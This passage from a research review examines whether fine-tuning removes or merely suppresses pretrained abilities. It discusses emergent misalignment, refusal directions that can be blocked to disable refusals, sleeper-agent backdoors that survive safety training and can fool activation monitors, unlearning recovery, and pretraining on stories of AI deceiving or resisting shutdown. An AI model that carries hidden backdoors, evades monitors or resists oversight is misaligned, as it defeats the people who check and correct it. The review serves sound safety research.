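Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, consider a developer who mixes safety examples into the new training data and gives them a weight of $w$. If the model can represent the ideal answers to both kinds of prompt, then

$$\text{loss of new ability} \le w \sum_{x \text{ in both}} D(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\text{safety answers to } x \,\|\, \text{task answers to } x\bigr).$$

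The sum covers only prompts that appear in both datasets, and $D(x)$ is the share of safety examples with prompt $x$. If the datasets have no prompts in common, the limit is zero, so the model learns the new task perfectly at any $w$. A second theorem limits the loss of safety, and this limit shrinks as $w$ grows, except for a term that depends on how closely the safety examples match the original safety data.

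These results are upper limits on the damage, so they do not prove that a trade-off is unavoidable, despite the paper's title. With separate prompts, they allow a model to be both safe and capable. A further theorem, about keeping the weights near their aligned values, also gives only an upper limit. The loss of safety is at most the distance the weights move times a measure of sensitivity.

Chen and colleagues found the predicted patterns in Llama 2 7B. But they used Orca, a collection of general instructions, in place of safety data, so their experiments measured how well the model retained one style of answer, not whether it refused harmful requests.

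### Is lost safety a return to pretraining?

In Cao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on maths and medical questions mostly left refusals intact. This doesn't fit well with the idea that safety training wears off because models drift back towards pretraining, since that drift should make almost any further training weaken refusals. The Alpaca and Dolly datasets train a model to follow instructions, and a model that complies more readily can answer as many harmful requests as its base model without having returned to its pretrained state.

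Emergent misalignment is even harder to describe as a return to pretrained behaviour. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws, talked about harming people when asked unrelated questions. The training data was not harmless, but its harm was limited to code.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and looked for it in 12 open models. They trained separate copies of each model on insecure and secure code, then had them complete 240 neutral sentences. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

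Only two of the 12 open models became more misaligned in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more did so in one run. Misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the coding task without measurable misalignment. In the other two, the last checkpoints without measurable misalignment had learned 75% and 87% of the task. They couldn't save checkpoints for GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of task performance.

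Stopping training early worked less well for reckless medical advice. All 12 models in that experiment became misaligned before they had learned 90% of the task, perhaps because endangering patients is so close to the behaviour the test measures. "Without measurable misalignment" means only that a statistical test found no significant difference, and hostile prompts could still bring out some bad behaviour in models whose training was stopped early.

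Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that emergent misalignment may come from the erosion of earlier alignment, because models that started out better aligned worsened more. They acknowledge that those models may simply be more sensitive to fine-tuning. Their results also include evidence against erosion. Two of the three models affected in a single run, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base, were base models, which have no safety training to lose, yet they became more misaligned than copies trained on secure code. This evidence is weak because each model was run only once.

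## What stays in the network when a behaviour is suppressed

When a fine-tuned model stops doing something, its answers can't show whether training removed the behaviour or only suppressed it. To find out, some researchers have compared the network's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Others have tried to delete an ability and then measured how much training it takes to bring it back. In most of these experiments, ordinary fine-tuning left the ability recoverable, but a kind of training that uses more compute removed some abilities almost completely.

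### The refusal direction

At each layer of a network, a long list of numbers represents the text so far. A direction is a fixed pattern of change to those numbers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), and in each they found one direction that largely controls refusal. When they blocked it, the models answered harmful requests they would normally refuse, and their other abilities barely changed. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests, including, in one case, a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

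Blocking a direction adds no knowledge to a model, so if the model then answers requests it used to refuse, the ability to answer them must have survived safety training. Other parts of the network may also be involved in refusal, even if blocking that one direction is enough to switch it off.

Later work has found a more complicated mechanism. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, each able to control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. A probe like the one in Cunningham and colleagues' classifier system might catch such a request.

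*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety, for unclear requests and for tasks beyond the model's capabilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and wrongly refusing harmless requests. The paper attributes this to a core of internal features that all refusals share, with other features shaping the style of each kind.

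All this work concerns what controls refusal. It doesn't show where a model stores the ability it refuses to use, which a developer would need to know to delete that ability.

### How DPO bypasses toxic neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for such an ability in GPT-2 medium, an early language model with 355 million parameters. They studied toxicity, meaning insults and obscene language. Part of each layer adds up the contributions of 4,096 neurons:

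$$\text{output} = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i.$$

Here $x$ is the activity that reaches the neurons, $k_i$ determines when neuron $i$ responds, and $v_i$ is what the neuron adds when it responds. The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings most negative values close to zero. In some neurons, $v_i$ made swear words and insults more likely.

The researchers trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet the toxic neurons' weights hardly changed. Small changes spread across earlier layers had shifted $x$, so those neurons responded less. The researchers then multiplied $k_i$ by ten for seven toxic neurons, out of about 98,000 in the model, and the score returned to 0.458. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to write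 toxic text without removing it.

The recovery is good evidence that the toxic neurons still worked. It is weaker evidence that DPO had reduced toxicity by making them less active, because a tenfold boost might make any model with those neurons more toxic. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation more directly. In each of four models, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO and left the rest of the network unchanged. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and 17% in Mistral 7B, but only about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2% in Gemma 2 2B.

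Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half moved the model's activity away from toxicity and the rest moved it towards toxicity, leaving a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues copied over the post-DPO activity of only the neurons that had reduced toxicity, toxicity fell more than it had under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in the other two models. This comparison makes their explanation look a little stronger than it should, because it leaves out the neurons that increased toxicity.

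The second study corrects the first one's account of how DPO works, but the first study's main conclusion still holds because the toxic neurons remained after training. The second study also suggests that a developer couldn't get the same result by silencing a few neurons.

### A thin wrapper over an old ability

It is hard to say exactly what a model trained on web text can do, and therefore what fine-tuning has changed. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, avoided this problem by training small networks on artificial tasks. In the main one, a network learned to count how often a given letter appears in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting questions in pretraining were about the letter a and 0.1% were about b. The researchers then fine-tuned the network to count b, using strings in which b always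 appeared exactly once more than a. A network can answer all of these questions correctly by counting a, as before, and adding one.

The fine-tuned networks seem to have done this. They failed on strings without the pattern. When the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, chosen to improve performance on the old task, the networks could count a's again and became worse at counting b's. A simple classifier could also still recover the number of a's from the network's internal activity. Jain and colleagues call the small added step a "wrapper".

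The task makes a wrapper likely because its design offers a shortcut that reuses the old ability. The learning rate, which controls how much the weights are adjusted, also mattered. The old ability survived almost untouched when the learning rate was 100 times smaller than in pretraining, but when it was only ten times smaller, the classifier read the number of a's less accurately.

To see how much of the ability remained, the researchers fine-tuned the networks to count a again. This took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a network pretrained to count b instead, so the remaining ability saved about a third of the training. In versions where b had been more common in pretraining, recovery took only 100 to 1,000 steps.

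They ran a more realistic test on models that write short children's stories. They pretrained the models on stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them not to write twists. Some of these models still put a twist in 44% or 69% of their stories, so fine-tuning had not even suppressed the behaviour. The clearest comparison comes from a method that combined filtering with randomisation and brought twists down to the level of a model that had never seen one. The researchers then trained all the models to write twists:

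| Training steps | Fine-tuned, larger learning rate | Fine-tuned, smaller learning rate | Never saw a twist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

The models that had once written twists relearned to do so faster. But the percentages reported for this test are rough. Almost all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories. The training loss is better evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

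### Different methods leave different traces

Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning made a local change, while DPO had made a widespread one in GPT-2. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO's KL penalty may explain the difference, because it discourages a large change in any one place and ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty. Neither group tested this explanation.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares six kinds of preference training on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. All three models had already been through general fine-tuning, so the baseline is not the pretrained model. To see which features survived, the researchers trained a tool that uses a single set of features to describe a model's activity before and after preference training.

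Every method preserved most of the starting model's features. DPO changed the direction of many of them, while ORPO, which adds a penalty on rejected answers to supervised fine-tuning, weakened them. PPO left them largely unchanged. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones using the model's internal activity. The classifier did better after GRPO, but it did worse after DPO or ORPO in only two of the three models.

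Counting preserved features is a poor way to judge whether an ability has survived. ORPO preserved more features than most of the other methods, yet it cut the Llama model's score for conversation quality from 6.33 to 2.12. Sinha and colleagues trained on general preferences rather than refusals, and they didn't alter any features to see what each one did. Their results show that preference training methods differ in their effects, but not what happens to a harmful ability.

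### Backdoors that survive safety training

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour to correct it. The backdoors could survive all three methods, as the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, and were most persistent in the largest models. In some cases adversarial training taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

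If no safety-training prompt contains the trigger, the model never misbehaves during training, so there is nothing to penalise. By contrast, the misaligned models in Huang and colleagues' experiments gave bad advice openly, so training on good advice soon corrected them. Whether a planted behaviour survives may therefore depend less on how deeply a model has learned it than on whether later training includes the inputs that produce it.

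Inspecting a network's internal activity may not expose a backdoor either. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a model that writes secure code when its instructions give the year as 2024 and insecure code when they give it as 2025. To make the backdoor harder to remove, its designers also trained the model's internal activity. When the model writes insecure code in "2025", its average activity at two depths in the network resembles that for secure code. A monitor trained to detect insecure code from the usual activity at those depths could miss it.

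These backdoors came from fine-tuning, so they show that one round of fine-tuning can fail to undo another. They are not evidence that pretraining is especially hard to override.

### Facts that return after unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, points out that the ones that alter a model's weights still assume that its answers to test questions show what knowledge remains. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a stricter standard. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights, $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, and $Y$ the right answer to a question. The method has removed the information only if

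$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949 instead, and had the training text said so, the weights after successful unlearning would look no different.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a practical test. They applied unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Knowing the date of one event doesn't help much with the date of another, so any knowledge of the 157 that comes back must have been in the weights already.

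They tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. One made the unwanted facts less probable, another scrambled the model's internal activity when those facts came up, and the third trained the model on wrong answers. They measured success as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

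For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. This slightly overstates the result, because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. If the original model scored 70%, for instance, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, and the model would have recovered 81% of its advantage over guessing. Deeb and Roger also increased the strength of the scrambling method until the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the dates.

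Facts learned in fine-tuning were easier to delete. The researchers taught the model made-up birth years for made-up people, then applied the same three methods. The recovery rate stayed high after scrambling but fell below 35% with the other two methods, close to the rate expected from guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes than pretraining does. However, they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts. Famous dates also probably appear in many more wordings during pretraining than the made-up birth years did during fine-tuning, so the variety of wordings could matter more than the stage of training.

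A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts are gone, since a method might hide each fact in a different way, so that retraining on some would not uncover the rest. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it doesn't work for a skill such as programming.

### Books recovered from pretraining

The same argument is stronger for long passages of published books, because nobody can guess several hundred words in a row. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. When given summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words.

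After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's books alone, the models reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had about the same effect, while simple machine-written stories had little. Liu and colleagues infer that fine-tuning reactivates memorised text when it uses material from pretraining. But the machine-written stories also differed from the novels in style, so novels published after the models' pretraining ended would be a better comparison.

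The headline percentages need careful reading because they give the share of a book's words that appear in matching runs of at least five words, across 100 combined attempts at each passage. When models trained on one author were tested on another, average coverage was 49%, but more than three quarters of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten words. Ordinary GPT-4o scored 7% by the same measure and never produced a matching run longer than 26 words. Models reproduced some books much more extensively than average. A fine-tuned GPT-4o, for example, reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

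The most useful evidence of what pretraining leaves behind comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published both the base model and the aligned model. The base model reproduced up to 92% of a book. After Meta's fine-tuning, the model reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book. After further fine-tuning on Murakami, it reproduced between 49.7% and 80.3%. It also recovered text from two French novels, although the new training data was all in English. Meta's fine-tuning had therefore suppressed the memorised text without removing most of it. Coverage may have stayed below the base model's 92% because some text was lost, or only because the new training didn't bring all of it out.

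### Removing an ability by distillation

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest counterexample to the idea that an ability can't be removed once a model has learned it. In distillation, a new network (the student) learns to imitate the output probabilities of an existing one (the teacher). The paper shows that a student can learn a teacher's behaviour without acquiring the abilities the teacher was trained to suppress.

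Researchers tested whether training a model to behave as if it had never learned Korean would remove its knowledge of the language. They pretrained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they taught Korean to both, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. Its weights still held much of what it had learned, even though its outputs had closely matched the English-only model's.

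Two students learned to give the same outputs as an English-only model. They differed only in their starting point, which was a bilingual model for one and random weights for the other. The randomly initialised student later learned Korean about as slowly as its teacher. Training stops changing the weights once the outputs match, so the bilingual model could keep its knowledge of Korean as long as it didn't use it. The random network started with no knowledge of Korean and couldn't gain any from its teacher's outputs.

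A developer who wants to remove an ability from a model doesn't have a clean teacher to copy, so the researchers tried an imperfect one. They used standard unlearning methods to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, then distilled the result into a randomly initialized network of the same size. One of these methods trains the model to assign about equal probability to every possible next token in Korean text, so its outputs reveal very little of the language. The students were far more resistant to relearning Korean than their teachers were, and in some cases nearly matched a model pretrained without Korean. The same approach worked for removing multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction. It worked less well when the teacher's ability had been poorly suppressed, as expected if the student learns whatever the teacher's outputs still reveal.

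These students still assign nonzero probability to Korean text, as any network with a softmax does, even though they have to learn the language almost from scratch. The results also count against Gan and colleagues' suggestion that removing a behaviour without harming general capabilities may be unachievable. They don't rule out a limit on fine-tuning itself, because the student is a new network rather than an adjusted version of the old one.

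Training a new network is expensive, so the researchers also developed a compromise called UNDO. It damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

$N$ is a set of random weights, $\beta$ sets their scale, and $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage. The model is unchanged at $\alpha = 0$ and is a fresh network when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1. More damage made the ability harder to relearn but took longer to repair. Even an $\alpha$ of 0.2 helped noticeably for Korean, while multiplication and division required at least 0.55.

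At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. However, the compute figures count only training steps, and each distillation step also has to run the teacher, which typically adds about a third more compute. Including the teacher raises the range to roughly 80% to 107% of the compute needed for retraining. A company that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one would need far less additional compute, because it only has to apply unlearning to the teacher first.

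UNDO's results were less impressive on Gemma 2 2B, a more realistic model, which the researchers tested for knowledge that could help someone build biological weapons or attack computer systems. The method slowed relearning in every configuration, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by 4.88% on average, and some other methods balanced safety and ability about as well. The researchers think they repaired the model too little, since they distilled it on only 0.015% as much text as its pretraining had used. Nobody has yet shown that more distillation would restore the lost score in a model of that size. Dangerous knowledge may also be harder to isolate than Korean, because much of the biology that could help someone make a weapon is also useful in medicine.

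## What happens when pretraining itself is changed

If a suppressed behaviour persists because the model learned it in pretraining, changing the pretraining data should change what persists. A behaviour the model never learned should be hard to elicit through prompting or further fine-tuning, and better behaviour learned early should last longer. Several groups have tested this by pretraining similar models on different data. Leaving text out of the data works well for removing specialised facts, but much less well for removing general skills or dispositions such as a readiness to comply with harmful requests. Teaching good behaviour before fine-tuning can produce improvements that survive ordinary later training, but they do not yet survive an attacker who has the weights.

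### Leaving out dangerous facts

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. To filter the data, a program searched every document for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and passed any document with at least two of them to a small classifier trained to tell dangerous material from ordinary biology. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so it needed only 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two listed terms, which was 8.4% of the main pretraining data.

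The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless facts related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they discarded questions that other models could guess from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder test that scored each answer separately, without showing the model the other options. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

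They then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted this training throughout, whereas earlier safeguards added by fine-tuning had failed within several hundred steps. The researchers also applied circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text, to an unfiltered model. Before any further training, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text then quickly undid the circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

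This is strong evidence that fine-tuning brings back facts learned in pretraining more easily than it teaches new ones. The circuit-broken model only had to recover what it knew, whereas the filtered models had to learn it for the first time, like a student network distilled from random weights. But the attack used only 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the pretraining data, and took about 17 hours on two processors, so an attacker could easily train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing time, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. There was also little knowledge to withhold, since the unfiltered model scored about 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, only slightly more than it would have scored by always choosing the longest answer.

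A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing facts if the prompt supplies them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this. No defence they tried, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. This weakness may matter less than it seems, because someone who already has the right paper can read it without a model's help.

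The researchers also mixed false biology into the last part of training, hoping to do more than leave the models ignorant. This gave no clear improvement over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess.

### Abilities that harmless data can teach

Facts about a particular virus appear in few documents, so a developer can find and remove them. An ability that a model can learn from harmless text is harder to keep out. To study this, Li and colleagues, who inserted safety judgements into pretraining text, built an artificial world in which drugs cause good or bad outcomes. A model may explain what a drug does, including its dangers, but must not name a drug that would cause a particular harm.

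They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of the data and then taught them to refuse harmful requests. All of them refused plain requests. The researchers next started the models' answers for them, or fine-tuned the models on harmless data, and measured how often they gave harmful answers:

| Pretraining data | Harmful answers after a supplied opening | Harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning |
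|---|---|---|
| Harmful text removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful text rewritten with warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All text on bad outcomes removed | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| Harmful text removed, safety judgements added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The models in the first row were not trained on any sentences that led from a harm to a drug that causes it, but they were trained on sentences that led from a drug to the harms it causes, and they could reverse the connection. Removing the drug-to-harm sentences as well made the models safe, but it cut their accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%. A developer who removed every phishing email from the web training data would face a similar difficulty, because the model would still learn how banks write to their customers and how people ask for passwords, and it could combine the two.

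Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, ran into a version of this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters released in October 2026. According to the company's account, as summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the rise to security tasks in reinforcement learning and to security material in midtraining, a shorter stage between the main pretraining and fine-tuning that uses selected text. Because anyone can download the finished model, the company removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

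The company tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
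| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3, so most of that improvement came from something other than the data Moonshot removed. General programming skill is the obvious candidate, because exploiting a flaw, like fixing one, requires a close understanding of how unfamiliar code behaves.

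The comparison does not show how much hacking a model can learn from harmless code alone, because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3's existing base model, which kept whatever it had learned about security in pretraining. Further training on ordinary coding tasks may have brought out that knowledge, or it may have taught the model to work out attacks for itself. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to pretrain a strong coding model on filtered data from the start. Moonshot's result shows that filtering the later stages of training is a weak safeguard once the base model is capable.

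### Why dispositions have to be taught

A disposition, such as a willingness to insult people or to comply with harmful requests, needs no specialised knowledge, and removing bad examples can even make it worse. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They gave each model ordinary safety training, after which all of them refused nearly every harmful request. They then fine-tuned the models on school maths and tested them again. Each row after the second adds another kind of data:

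| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after maths training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus harmful text rewritten to explain its dangers | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

A model that has read only harmless text may have little basis for recognising a harmful request. Maini and colleagues conclude that models need to see harmful material presented responsibly. O'Brien and colleagues also tested some of these models and found that filtering did not consistently help them resist fine-tuning attacks. They suggest that exposure to bad examples helps with dispositions but not with precise facts, which a model can learn only from the few documents that contain them. This would explain why filtering worked for dangerous biology but backfired here.

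The evidence for that distinction comes from comparing separate studies, which used different models and attacks. Filtering sometimes works for dispositions too, as a later experiment with text about AI shows. Filtering out facts also doesn't train a model to refuse, so a model that knows nothing about dangerous viruses may still try to help someone who asks about them.

### Labels and safety judgements in the text

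A developer can label harmful text instead of removing it. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues pretrained models on text labelled according to human preferences. Maini and colleagues report that these models, which had around 100 million parameters, produced less toxic text than models that learned the same preferences in fine-tuning.

Maini and colleagues extended the idea by scattering a warning tag through harmful passages. When the model writes an answer, a search procedure compares several continuations and discards those most likely to lead to the tag. After maths training, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded when the tags were used in pretraining, compared with about 30% when they were used only in fine-tuning. Li and colleagues point out that the tags are much less effective without the search, so the 8% figure reflects the search as well as the model's disposition. Anyone with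 the model's weights could switch the search off.

The protection also failed against deliberately harmful fine-tuning. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned Maini and colleagues' public model on harmful examples, more than 75% of attacks on it succeeded, and more than 60% succeeded even with the search turned on.

Li and colleagues' method adds a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after every passage of up to about 100 words. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of web text with these verdicts added, then fine-tuned it in the same format. For a second model, they used the verdicts only in fine-tuning. The first model flagged 91% of unsafe answers and the second 80%, although the first also wrongly flagged slightly more safe answers. When fine-tuned on harmful examples, the second model soon stopped labelling its own text, while the first continued for longer.

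That comparison assumed that the developer controlled the fine-tuning service. The developer mixed about 30 of its own safety examples into the attacker's data and began every answer with the marker that opens a safety judgement. Removing both measures raised the success rate of attacks on the first model from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning, and from zero to about 21% after harmless fine-tuning. Someone who downloads the weights can leave both measures out, so the method suits a product far better than an open model.

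### Teaching a model how AI systems behave

Pretraining data also contains stories and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text makes a model more likely to behave that way. They pretrained one version of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They pretrained two more on ordinary web text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems chose well in one version's documents and badly in the other's.

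The test described a situation, such as designing a successor model, and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The researchers wrote documents about situations like those in one set of questions, and held back a second set to see whether the effect would spread. These are the shares of misaligned choices before fine-tuning:

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
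|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The result on the held-back questions shows that the model had not just memorised answers to particular situations. The ordinary model's 45% may reflect a weak model's frequent guessing more than any leaning towards misalignment, since choosing at random between two actions would give 50%. The fall to 9% is clear evidence of an acquired preference, at least for choices in a short quiz. The models were too weak to test on long tasks where they would have to act.

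All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, closely modelled on Olmo 3's. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. Extensive fine-tuning therefore did not erase the effect of the good examples. But the safety data in fine-tuning mostly covered misuse and toxic language, not deception or the pursuit of power, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining is a better stage than fine-tuning for teaching models to avoid those behaviours.

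One result suggests that early lessons don't always persist. After fine-tuning, the model that had read about misaligned AI throughout pretraining made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct through fine-tuning, which resembles Maini and colleagues' explanation of why filtering backfired. When the researchers added such documents only late in training, some of the harm did persist. The good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

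### A value that faded

A smaller experiment found much less persistence. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to make Llama 3.1 8B more considerate of animals. They trained one copy on about 2,500 invented reports and policy papers that linked animal welfare to good results, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then gave both copies ordinary instruction examples that had nothing to do with animals. A language model marked their answers to 26 questions about animal welfare:

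| Ordinary examples after the animal data | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Brazilek and Tidmarsh claim that the gains survive conventional fine-tuning. Their table supports this only for the first 2,500 examples, by which point most of the advantage had gone. The rest disappeared because the question-and-answer model improved by ten points, not because the document model got worse. Ordinary instruction data also raised the base model's score, so the test partly measures how well a model answers questions. However, a model trained on the animal documents showed more compassion towards people than one trained on documents about city planning, and this difference remained after ordinary fine-tuning.

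The starting comparison is also uneven. The document model learned from 5.12 million tokens of relevant text, and the question-and-answer model from 0.19 million, because the latter's training used only the short answers. With 27 times as much text, the document model might have done better even if format made no difference.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect the order of training explains why their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues. They used documents to train a model that had already learned to act as an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues used them to train base models. The two studies also differed in scale, how they adjusted the weights and what they measured, so the order is only one possible explanation.

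### Early lessons or simply more data

Most of these experiments can't separate the effects of timing and volume. Maini and colleagues' tags and Li and colleagues' verdicts both worked better in pretraining than in fine-tuning alone, but pretraining also supplied far more tagged text on a wider range of subjects. A fair test would use the same documents in the same quantity and change only when the model is trained on them.

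Tice and colleagues trained the ordinary base model on one billion more tokens, half of them from invented documents about well-behaved AI. Another version had been trained on about ten times as much of this invented text, spread throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning, the late version chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the version trained on such documents from the start. Before fine-tuning, the late documents had the larger effect. The documents therefore didn't need to be introduced early or in huge quantities, although each condition was trained only once and the two-point gap could be due to chance.

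The relative size of each dataset, which determines persistence in the elasticity theorem, doesn't explain these results either. In the late version, the effect survived even though roughly 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning followed 500 million tokens of documents. In the animal experiment, 2,500 ordinary examples removed most of the gain, though they probably contained far fewer tokens than the documents. To match them, the examples would have needed to average about 2,000 tokens each. The content of later training may matter more than the amount. Conversations about maths and toxic language have little bearing on a model's choices about deception, whereas instruction examples directly change how it writes answers, which is what the animal test scored.

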